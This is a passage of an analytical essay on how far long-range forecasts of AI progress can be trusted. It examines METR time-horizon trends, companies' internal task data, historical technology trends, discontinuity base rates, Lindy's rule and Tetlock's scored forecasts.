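where *h* is the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the success curve. For the leading model of April 2026, the horizons of 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80% imply a β of about 0.8. Its 95% horizon would then be about 27 minutes and its 99% horizon about three and a half minutes. At one doubling every 131 days, the 95% horizon would take nearly two years to reach 17.4 hours, and the 99% horizon about three. These figures lie far out on the fitted curve, where METR's data constrain it least.

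How reliable an AI must be depends on what happens to its work. A reader commenting on Marcus's article points out that a 50% success rate is very useful to a researcher who checks each result and discards the failures, but disastrous for a product that sends its output straight to customers. Failures also cluster on particular tasks, as GPT-5's did. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts in METR's data would be all successes or all failures. The real figure is 83%. Someone who knew which tasks a model can do could therefore expect it to succeed at those tasks more than 50% of the time, though they would have to learn which tasks these are for each kind of work.

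### Measurements inside OpenAI and Google

The best evidence on the gap between tests and work comes from AI companies' records of how their own staff use AI. In September 2026, OpenAI released monthly success rates on internal research tasks in *Research acceleration*, followed by a longer series in November. Google published similar data for a single period. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared both companies' figures with what the benchmarks would predict at an 80% success rate.

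| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of real task completed 80% of the time | about 9 minutes | about 16 minutes |
| Benchmark-based estimate, as a multiple of this | 41 | 33 |
| Benchmark-based estimate implied by these figures | about 6 hours | about 9 hours |

Naam already adjusted the OpenAI figure upward in the AI's favor, to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. He finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

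Part of the gap was expected. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. The *AI 2027* forecasters had also warned that real work might lag behind METR's tests. Allowing for the full tenfold difference still leaves gaps of factors of about 4 and 3, or roughly two doublings. The benchmark horizons are also uncertain. METR's tests had become too easy for the newest models, so Naam relied on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If that rule overstates the newest models' horizons by a factor of two, the gap halves.

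A constant gap between METR's time horizons and those on real work would matter less than a growing one. If horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter, every forecast date would be five doublings later, or about 1.8 years at 131 days each. But Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. If so, METR's trend is too steep for real work.

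OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look quite different. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore finished a larger share of the longer tasks in October than of the shorter tasks in March.

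A rough calculation shows how both findings can be true. The next table uses the same kind of curve as METR, drawn through those two groups of tasks, with each group placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

| Success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
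| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 4 months |

The 80% row comes from extending the curve well below the shortest task in either group, so a small change in the percentages would change that row a lot. Still, the pattern fits Naam's finding of slow growth at 80%, and the doubling time at 50% is not far from METR's. If the pattern is real, METR's trend is a fair guide to how fast AI is improving at work that someone will check, but a poor one to how fast AI is becoming reliable. The choice of success rate would then affect the forecast's slope as well as its starting point.

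Changes in what researchers ask for could also produce some of this pattern. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have delegated different tasks as the models improved. Success rates would understate progress if staff began delegating harder tasks, and overstate it if they learned what agents do well and delegated more of that. The effect could be large, because success ranged from 79% on monitoring training runs to 25% on writing code for the systems that run finished models, a much wider gap than the one between the two task-length groups.

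People have used Naam's work to argue against fast forecasts in general. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites one of Naam's charts in reply to a critic who had extrapolated METR's and Epoch AI's trends to very short timelines. The data show that a nine-hour horizon on tests doesn't mean nine hours of dependable work, but they give much less support to a confident forecast of slow progress. OpenAI's comparison covers seven months at one company, so extending it even one year ahead is already a long-range forecast.

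### Abilities with no trend to extend

Ege Erdil raised the opposite objection in a March 2025 essay for Epoch AI. He argues that extrapolating from AI's performance on present tasks underestimates progress, because it leaves out tasks that AI can't yet do at all. His example is a table of AI's abilities that the researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016. It has no entry for answering questions, reading comprehension, generating images, programming or mathematics. Someone who extrapolated every ability in the table would have missed the ones that mattered most nine years later.

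Erdil applies this to Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the roughly 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect, and assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. Total savings of about 15% on those tasks give an overall gain of less than 1%. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for a better version of today's language models. But over ten years he expects AI to take on many tasks outside the original 20%, and the estimate doesn't count them.

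METR has since tested some abilities of this kind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

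Those results are discouraging about current models, but they can't be used to predict when models will succeed, because a success rate of zero shows no trend to extrapolate. It could stay at zero for years or start rising with the next model. Training by reward suits work that can be checked, so progress is likely to be slower on choosing a research direction than on writing code. How much slower is unknown, but anyone forecasting the automation of AI research needs to know, because deciding what to study is part of that research.

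For tasks AI can't yet do, Erdil proposes reasoning from the human brain instead. The brain is evidence that a certain amount of computing power, training and data is enough to learn any task people can do. He thinks AI developers already have enough of all three for most tasks and lack only a good enough learning algorithm. Finding one might take as little computation as the field has already used, which he puts at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, or as much as 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for what evolution could have used.

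He then spreads the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude in that range. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 orders of magnitude between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, which gives a 20% chance of success. Halving this to allow for errors in the model leaves a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil thinks the true figure is higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

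This method doesn't require a threshold test score, but it does require a range, and the answer depends heavily on that range. With an upper limit of 10³⁶ instead of 10⁴⁵, the first step would give 50%. The argument also assumes, without showing, that each order of magnitude is equally likely. That is a sensible way to spread probability when little is known, and it produces a broad forecast. Erdil gives a good reason to keep some probability on early dates even where present AI fails completely, but his argument doesn't justify confidence in those dates.

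### From a measure to an event

To use METR's line to date an event such as the automation of AI research, a forecaster would have to say which tasks AI must do, how reliably, and how much checking people will still provide. Those choices fix a height. Nguyen and Fithian offer five questions for judging whether a measure can then stand in for the ability of interest:

1. Do the tasks represent the real ones?
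2. Do one number for each task's difficulty and one for each AI's ability describe the results well enough?
3. Does human time mean the same thing across tasks, and have researchers measured it well?
4. Does it predict which tasks AI will succeed at?
5. Do equal steps in it mean equal gains in ability?

They assume favourable answers to the first three questions and examine the last two. For METR's software tasks, the answers are favourable on the fourth question overall, and on the fifth except between 2 and 30 minutes. Most of the objections from Witkin, Marcus and Naam concern the first and third questions, which need evidence from outside the test.

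The most useful evidence would be a record of how the same models perform on tests and at real work over several releases, which would show whether the gap between the two is steady. A month of work (167 hours) at 80% success is 9.3 doublings from Naam's 16 minutes for OpenAI. If real work keeps pace with a test trend that doubles every 131 days, getting there takes 3.3 years. If the gap doubles every year, it takes 5.2 years, and if the gap halves every year, it takes about 2.5. Forecasters could test the link by using each new model's test results to predict its success rate on a company's internal tasks, and publishing the prediction before the company reports its data.

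Such tests depend on what the companies disclose. OpenAI now publishes a monthly series, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even a complete record of internal tasks would not measure the event being forecast. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of agents' work, because research has many possible bottlenecks. A forecaster would also need to know how much faster research goes when AI completes more of the tasks, and which parts of the work would still have to wait for people.

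## What the history of comparable technologies can supply

Under the argument's first premise, a forecaster who can't rely on a short trend might still be confident because of how similar technologies developed. The usual method is to choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a base rate. For example, an official can estimate how late a new railway will open by looking at how late earlier railways opened. The method is harder to apply to AI because people disagree about which past cases AI resembles.

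### Four classes AI might belong to

In an essay on common mistakes in predicting AI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) describes episodes that fit three of the obvious classes. Others think AI has no precedent.

| Reference class | Episode | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing technology | Gordon Moore extended a trend in chips by ten years, and it lasted about fifty | Progress can stay regular for decades |
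| General-purpose technology | Companies sold computers from the 1950s, but in 1987 hardly any consumer products contained a microprocessor | Large effects come decades after the technology |
| Research goal with false dawns | People overestimated AI in the 1960s and again in the 1980s | Present excitement is weak evidence that success is near |
| Something without precedent | None | No base rate at all |

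Moore's law is about the pace of improvement, while the slow spread of computers is about how long a technology takes to change daily life once it exists. Brooks's other example of slow spread is GPS. The United States began launching the satellites in 1978 to help its forces place bombs precisely, first used them for that in 1991, and did not generally accept their value until the early 2000s. Such cases may be a good guide to when AI will change the economy, but they are a poor guide to when AI could automate AI research. A forecaster who uses them to predict a delay of decades has to show that the event being forecast depends on wide adoption.

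Past failures are a reason to distrust enthusiasm, but they don't show how far away success is. People failed at powered flight many times before succeeding in 1903, and they have failed many times at goals that nobody has reached yet.

Combining the classes doesn't remove the problem. Suppose one class suggests a 60% chance of some event within ten years and another suggests 10%. A forecaster who gives the first class a quarter of the weight gets about 23%, and one who gives it three quarters gets about 48%. The weights depend on the forecaster's view of what AI is like, which the past cases can't settle. Even within a class, someone who expects fast progress can cite the Wright brothers, and someone who expects slow progress can cite the flying car.

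### Airspeed records

Individual cases show what a forecaster would have had to understand at the time. In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander describes the history of airspeed records as three or four generations of technology, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it reached its limits, then a better one replaced it. He says the last generation, ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic or political reason to build anything faster.

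The average pace of airspeed gains changed sharply in the mid-1950s. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, reports in *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* that the record rose by an average of 16 mph a year from 1903 until the mid-1950s, then by 129 mph a year until 1965. The faster pace began with the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that flew at 1,132 mph in March 1956. According to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, this beat the previous year's record by more than 300 mph, which was 19 years of progress at the old rate.

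In 1955, extending the existing trend in the airspeed record would have given a forecast below 1,000 mph for 1965, but the actual record that year was about 2,100 mph. Extending the 1955–1965 trend to 1976 would have given about 3,500 mph, but the actual figure was about 2,200. The first forecast would have been much too low and the second much too high, though each looked only about ten years ahead. The first would also have drawn on half a century of data, far more than anyone has for AI.

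People who knew the engineering could have made better forecasts. The Fairey Delta 2 first flew in October 1954, 17 months before it set the record, so anyone who followed aircraft tests had good reason to expect a jump. Alexander thinks a smart engineer could also have worked out the ramjet's top speed, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for its successor. These forecasts would have required knowledge of particular machines and budgets, which the curve of past records does not contain.

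The limit also depends on what counts as a record. AI Impacts used official records for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power, which leaves out the considerably faster rocket planes launched from bombers.

### Solar panels and music players

Forecasters also often expect a limit too early. Alexander cites the International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook*, using a chart by A. E. Hoekstra. Each year the agency expected the pace of solar installation to level off or even fall slightly, but installation kept growing at the same rate. The United Nations made a similar mistake with countries whose birth rates were falling, repeatedly predicting that the decline would slow, but it continued.

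Both forecasters were right that the trend must end at some point, since a birth rate can't fall below zero and demand for electricity is limited. But knowing that a limit exists doesn't show when it will start to affect the trend. Alexander thinks people who expect AI progress to flatten make this mistake.

He chose these cases because growth levelled off late or not at all, so they can't show how often it levels off when expected. Brooks gives a good example of a trend that did level off. The memory in an iPod costing about $400 doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Another ten yearly doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the largest iPod that year had 128.

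The five data points on iPod memory fit an exponential perfectly, but the trend ended almost immediately. Brooks thinks customers stopped asking for more because 160 gigabytes could hold any reasonable person's music collection. A forecaster who had asked what the memory was for could have estimated that limit in advance. Asking the same about solar power would have shown that demand was far below its limit.

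Brooks gives three reasons why an exponential can fail:

1. The process reaches a physical limit.
2. Customers have enough, so nobody has a reason to pay for more.
3. The process was never exponential in the first place.

Moore's law lasted because engineers could keep halving the electric charge used to represent a bit without changing the bit's value. It faltered when so few electrons were left that quantum effects began to matter. Moore had only four data points in 1965, but his forecast worked because the charge could still be halved many times. The doubling time gradually lengthened from one year to more than two, so a forecast that extended the original pace for fifty years would have been badly wrong.

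Brooks thinks AI belongs under the third reason. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, took thirty years to succeed, and he says nobody saw its success coming. He expects there may be more such events, but says no law determines how often they happen. Ge and colleagues later took a similar view of METR's trend.

In 2017, Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That is now out of date, because models complete software tasks that take professionals many hours. His claim about breakthroughs has held up better, because nobody has found a law for them since. The more recent *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists related forecasting errors, including extending a trend that has no clear finish line and assuming that inputs will keep growing at the same rate.

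### Whether anyone can time an invention

In *Against AGI timelines*, Ben Landau-Taylor makes the stronger claim that the history of technology shows nobody can predict when something like artificial general intelligence will arrive. When people cite early engineers who correctly foresaw spaceflight, he replies that the same engineers produced many designs that nobody ever built. He also denies that success must be close if a forecaster can't think of any obstacles.

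Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised several objections:

- The unbuilt spacecraft would have cost as much as a superpower's whole economy produces, with no return, and people knew this at the time. General AI offers large profits soon.
- Some designs may have gone unbuilt because there was more than one workable way to reach space.
- Earlier excitement about AI came before there were widely useful systems, detailed tests, a record of steady gains and very large budgets.
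- There is no default forecast to fall back on, and the arguments for late dates are as sketchy as the arguments for early ones.

The point about money is a good reason to expect continued effort, though effort alone doesn't fix a date. The lack of a default is the most important objection, because it means Landau-Taylor's argument can't favour late dates. The commenter who raised it thinks someone can reasonably put the chance of general AI within ten years above 80%, even with very little to go on. But if the arguments on both sides are equally sketchy, a reasonable person could easily have reached a very different number, so 80% is hard to defend as more than a personal hunch. Another commenter thought the essay had the wrong title, since it argues well against certainty about dates but not against estimating them.

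Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* defends engineering analysis of technologies that don't exist yet. One of its examples is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who correctly argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. The first satellite was launched 54 years later. Like Szilard's warning about atomic weapons, Tsiolkovsky's calculation was about what was possible and didn't include a date.

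Taken literally, Landau-Taylor's claim is too strong. Moore forecast the number of components on a chip ten years ahead from a short record. But manufacturers already measured that number and knew how to make the chips. The claim is more convincing for inventions that nobody yet knows how to build. Whether automated AI research is such an invention depends on whether developers need a new method or only more of the present ones.

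### Counting the jumps

A few well-chosen examples can't show how often trends break. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to count the breaks. Daniel Kokotajlo was one of its four main authors.

One study looked for technologies that might have caused sudden progress, such as the printing press and the cotton gin, and collected data on 38 trends in about 21 areas. For each new data point, it calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend the value was. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by two a year. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump (or "discontinuity") is 95 years. The study ignored jumps of less than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well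 outside any plausible continuation.

| | All jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events account for the 14 jumps in the last column, because some events caused jumps in more than one trend. The largest jumps of any kind include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which advanced message speed by about 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and nuclear weapons, which advanced the energy released per unit of weight by about 7,000 years.

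About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had a large, robust jump. This overstates how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain them. It describes its result as a loose upper bound.

Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve the forecaster expected. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped 11 times relative to a linear or exponential trend, but never relative to a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster than an exponential. The passenger ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. AI forecasters have the same difficulty with METR's data, where a result that departs from one curve may fit another.

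The choice of measure also mattered. Large jumps appeared in 11 of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six trends that came closer to measuring a product's overall performance. Six trends is a small sample, but the difference suggests that sudden progress on one benchmark needn't mean sudden progress in what AI can do overall.

AI Impacts found that the rate of progress itself changed in several of the cases it studied. It treated this finding as secondary, but for long-range forecasts it may be the more useful one, because a changed rate adds more error to a distant forecast than a single moderate jump does.

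| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in Western Europe | doubling every 104 years | doubling every 43 years | 2.4 times |
| Flight airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 times |
| Highest superconducting temperature | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 times |
| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 times |

The land speed record is the most striking case. Jet-powered cars raised its rate of progress about ninetyfold, but no single record was a jump of ten years' progress when measured against all earlier records. A forecaster who watched only for jumps would have missed the change. The cases in the table were again selected, so they show how large such changes can be but not how common they are.

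Base rates from AI Impacts' study give very different forecasts for AI depending on whether the forecaster counts years or models. The average trend had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which implies a 1% chance of one in the next ten years. But 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. Developers have recently released about six leading models a year, so ten years at that rate would bring about 60 data points and a 57% chance of at least one jump.

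Neither figure means much for AI, because the study measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. If METR's task horizon doubles every seven months, a 100-year jump would be about 170 doublings. Even a ten-year jump would be 17 doublings, or a more than 100,000-fold increase from one model to the next. AI could change enough to invalidate every current forecast without showing a jump by this definition. AI Impacts included two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and the 2012 image-recognition program AlexNet, and found no ten-year jump in either.

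### Lindy's rule

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's rule when nobody understands a process and no reference class fits it. He explains the rule with two geysers. Signs show that one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should doubt that the first will erupt within the hour, because arriving at the very end of such a long wait would be an extraordinary coincidence. The second probably erupts every few minutes.

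Alexander applies this to AI by dating the present trend from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. Someone who treats AI progress as a complete mystery should then expect the trend to last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

The 22% comes from a short calculation. Suppose a trend has lasted *a* years so far and will last *T* years in total. If today is an ordinary moment in its life, the fraction that has already passed, *a*/*T*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within *t* more years if *T* is less than *a* + *t*, which happens when that fraction is greater than *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of this is

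1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*)

With *a* = 7 and *t* = 2, this gives 2/9, or 22%. With *t* = 10 years, it gives 10/17, or 59%. The rule's forecast is very broad, with an 80% interval for the end of the trend running from about nine months to 63 years ahead.

The result depends on when the trend began. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, another of Alexander's essays from May 2026, lists the main discoveries behind today's models, and several of them could mark its start.

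| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years | Ends within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 24% | 38% |
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| Alexander's choice, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% | 59% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 71% | 83% |

Alexander's own wording supports the last row. He says the median wait before a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since it last changed. METR's trend became steeper around the time the first reasoning models appeared, so by that standard it is only about two years old and has about an even chance of keeping its present shape for two more years.

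The rule estimates only the chance that today's rate will stop being a good guide. It gives no reason to expect AI progress to slow down rather than accelerate, because a trend can also end by speeding up, as this one did in 2024.

Applied to the earlier estimates, the rule gives the chance that each trend will last until models reach a task horizon of one work-year. METR's long-run trend is seven years old and would need to last about 3.7 more years, which the rule gives a 65% chance. The trend since 2024 is two years old and would need to last only 1.7 more years, but its chance of doing so is lower, at 54%.

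### How far to trust the rule

Lindy's rule has two versions that give different answers. The formula above makes the *median* remaining life equal to the present age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, uses the *mean* remaining life and takes it to be proportional to the age. If the mean remaining life equals the age, the chance that the trend ends within *t* years is 1 − (*a*/(*a* + *t*))². For a seven-year-old trend, this is 40% over two years and 83% over ten. Alexander's phrase "on average" fits either version, though his 22% comes from the median.

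The usual derivation, including the one given above, also has a flaw. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised the rule after visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it fell 20 years later. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age: A Critical Assessment* retells the story and criticises the reasoning.

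*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) explains the mistake more simply. Someone who comes across a process at a random moment is equally likely to be at any point in its life, but only until they learn its age. They should then take their prior beliefs about how long such processes last, rule out durations shorter than that age, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. In the extreme case, someone who knows that a film lasts two hours and that half an hour has passed can be sure that 90 minutes remain. Gott's formula gives the right answer only for one particular set of prior beliefs.

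Caves's example is the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917. In 1996, Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming a one-in-thirty chance each year, roughly the same as any other team's, would have given 26%. They won in 2005. One result proves little, but the 26% was the better forecast because it used a known fact about the process. Caves concludes that Gott's rule is suitable only when nothing about a process suggests how long it should last.

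AI progress doesn't quite meet that condition. Companies plan data centres years ahead, and Alexander notes that forecasters who study the details expect today's rate of scaling to remain possible for another few years. Where such knowledge exists, it should replace the rule. The rule is a reasonable fallback for later years, when nobody knows what companies will be able to build or whether new methods will arrive.

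Alexander uses Lindy's rule to challenge people who say AI will never reach some alarming level. He asks what their model of AI progress is or, if they don't have one, why they reject the rule. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is sure that progress will stop within a year, since under the rule a seven-year-old trend has only a one in eight chance of stopping that soon. But it also applies to anyone who is sure that the trend will continue for ten more years, because under the rule that is less likely than not.

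The rule can even seem to support late dates if it is applied instead to the wait for a machine that can do everything people can. AI research is about 70 years old and has not yet produced one, so the chance that the wait ends in the next ten years is 10/80, also one in eight. *Views on when AGI comes* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's reply that counting all years equally is wrong. Developers have been increasing computing power four times as fast as they did for most of the field's history, so they are trying out possible amounts of it much faster. If each coming year counts as four, the chance rises to 40/110, or 36%. It would be somewhat lower if recent years also counted for more. Shulman's method assumes that a lack of computing power is what has held AI back, which is a claim about causes that the rule can't test.

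### What a better record would need

The cases give a forecaster some useful questions. Is there a physical limit, and how far away is it? Will customers or governments stop paying before the trend reaches that limit? Is a machine that could break the trend already being tested, as the Fairey Delta 2 was in 1954? For both iPods and aircraft, someone could have answered at least one of these questions in advance. For AI, people can estimate limits on power and chips for the next few years, but nobody knows how much more progress present methods can produce or when the next method will arrive.

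To support a confident date, a forecaster would need a set of past technologies in which some measured ability rose towards a defined event. The set would have to include trends that stalled, and whoever chose the cases would have to do so without knowing how each one ended. It could then show how often a trend as young as METR's lasted long enough to reach its target, and how far off the predicted dates were. The existing collections weren't built for this. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies had all improved, and the data on them mostly measure cost, while AI Impacts chose its 38 trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps.

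## How long-range forecasts have turned out

Old forecasts also provide evidence, because we can compare them with what happened. If people had often been right 10 or 25 years ahead without a firm trend or a deep understanding, the argument's first premise would be too strict. This is hard to test because few old forecasts are clear enough to score, and very few of those are about AI.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

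The grantmaker Open Philanthropy needed to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more, so Luke Muehlhauser looked on its behalf for a usable record of past forecasts. He found several large collections and commissioned another study, but learned little from any of them.

Some old forecasts are hard to check because their wording is vague. In 1964, forecasters expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use at some point between 1971 and 1991. Whether they were right depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people, millions or billions. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that might have settled it gave different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

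Few forecasters said how sure they were, so their accuracy can't be compared with their confidence. Someone who claimed 90% confidence but was right half the time, for example, was overconfident. Muehlhauser also usually had no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so he couldn't tell whether correct forecasts reflected skill or easy questions. The forecasters had little reason to be careful, because in most cases nobody planned to check their answers.

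AI forecasts can also be hard to score because their terms are ambiguous. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere reports that a colleague knows of at least five definitions of human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI). The same forecast could be right under one definition and wrong under another.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The best record of how long-range forecasts turn out comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades testing expert predictions. In his earlier work, he found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they predicted about five years ahead. In 2015 he wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

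In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Some were subject experts and the rest were well-informed generalists. They estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible changes to national borders, including secessions. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of being right. Over 25 years, the event happened in 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases.

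Each forecast got a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, the experts averaged 0.034 and the generalists 0.057. On borders, the experts did no better than the generalists (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew 2.5 times as fast with lead time as they did on nuclear weapons.

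Forecasters can easily get low (good) scores when most of the events they forecast don't happen. Sempere cites an expert score of 0.07 for 25-year forecasts. Someone who gave every nuclear case a 12% chance, the true rate, would have scored about 0.10, though nobody could have known that rate in advance. So the experts had real skill, but their advantage looks smaller than the 0.07 suggests on its own.

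*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the team's reply to commentators, includes a more informative measure, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
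| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The nuclear experts' forecasts were almost as accurate over 25 years as over five. On average, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71% to 75% chance of becoming nuclear powers within 25 years, and all three tested weapons. The generalists gave them 51% to 54%. The experts also gave Iran a 52% chance, but it has not become a declared nuclear power.

One commentator, Treisman, attributes the difference between forecasts of nuclear proliferation and forecasts of border changes to how regular the causes are. To build a nuclear bomb, a country needs the technology, the money, and leaders who think it is worth the sanctions, and experts can check each of these conditions. Borders change for many unrelated reasons, so knowing a lot about one dispute helps little in forecasting the next.

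This is good evidence for the first premise. The nuclear experts had no trend to extend, but they seem to have understood the process. However, they were judging which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within a period, not in which year. They also knew that a bomb could be built, since several countries had done it. Someone forecasting the automation of AI research has to predict when a single event will happen, with no list of candidates to rank and no earlier case to learn from.

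The evidence is also limited. Only three countries account for all the nuclear changes. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to round to the nearest tenth, so 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history. Even the best experts, on questions that suited them, gave the future nuclear powers a probability of about 70% rather than 95%.

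Many forecasters also misjudged how risk adds up over time. If a country has a 10% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 41%. Most forecasters who gave at least 10% for five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods, though the nuclear experts came closest to the correct increase. Anyone who extends a short-range probability about AI to a longer period can make the same mistake.

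### Separating lead time from difficulty

Border forecasts became less accurate as lead time increased, but some records appear to show the opposite. On PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists post predictions, the average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead. This is probably because people ask easier questions about the distant future. For example, predicting that a country will still exist in ten years is easier than predicting next month's oil price. The same users also expected too much change, as events more than a year away happened less often than they had predicted.

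David Bernard of the research organisation Rethink Priorities compared forecasts of the same outcome made different lengths of time in advance. His data came from eight randomised trials in development economics, in which researchers gave some people cash, deworming pills or therapy and followed them for five to 20 years. He used a statistical method to predict the later effects from the early ones. For example, it could predict the effect of deworming on income after ten years from the first two years of data, or from the first six. The question is equally hard both times, so any difference in error comes from the lead time.

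The squared error rose by only 0.0009 a year, in units where the true effects of the treatments have a variance of 0.054. At that rate, the error would take 60 years to become as large as the variation the forecasts are meant to predict. But the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.0031, and at the upper end the error would take only 17 years to get that large. Bernard's data therefore can't show whether these forecasts lose much of their value within two decades or hardly any. He then assumes that the linear trend continues for centuries, an assumption he calls heroic.

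Trials like these also remove much of what makes AI hard to forecast. A recession or an epidemic affects both treated and untreated people, so most of its effect cancels out when researchers compare the two groups. AI progress has no comparison group, so nothing would cancel out the effect of a war over Taiwan on when AI milestones are reached. The slow growth of forecast error in development economics is therefore weak evidence that forecasts of AI dates hold up equally well.

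### The first predictions of human-level AI

Only the oldest long-range AI forecasts have had time to resolve. Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources for many of them. He puts the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973, when some of the field's founders thought that machines with human-level intelligence might be only a couple of decades away.

| Year | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
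|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer will be world chess champion within 10 years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines will set off an explosion of scientific progress around 1978 | Did not happen |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | Did not happen |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | A machine far more intelligent than any person will exist around 1994, give or take ten years | Did not happen |

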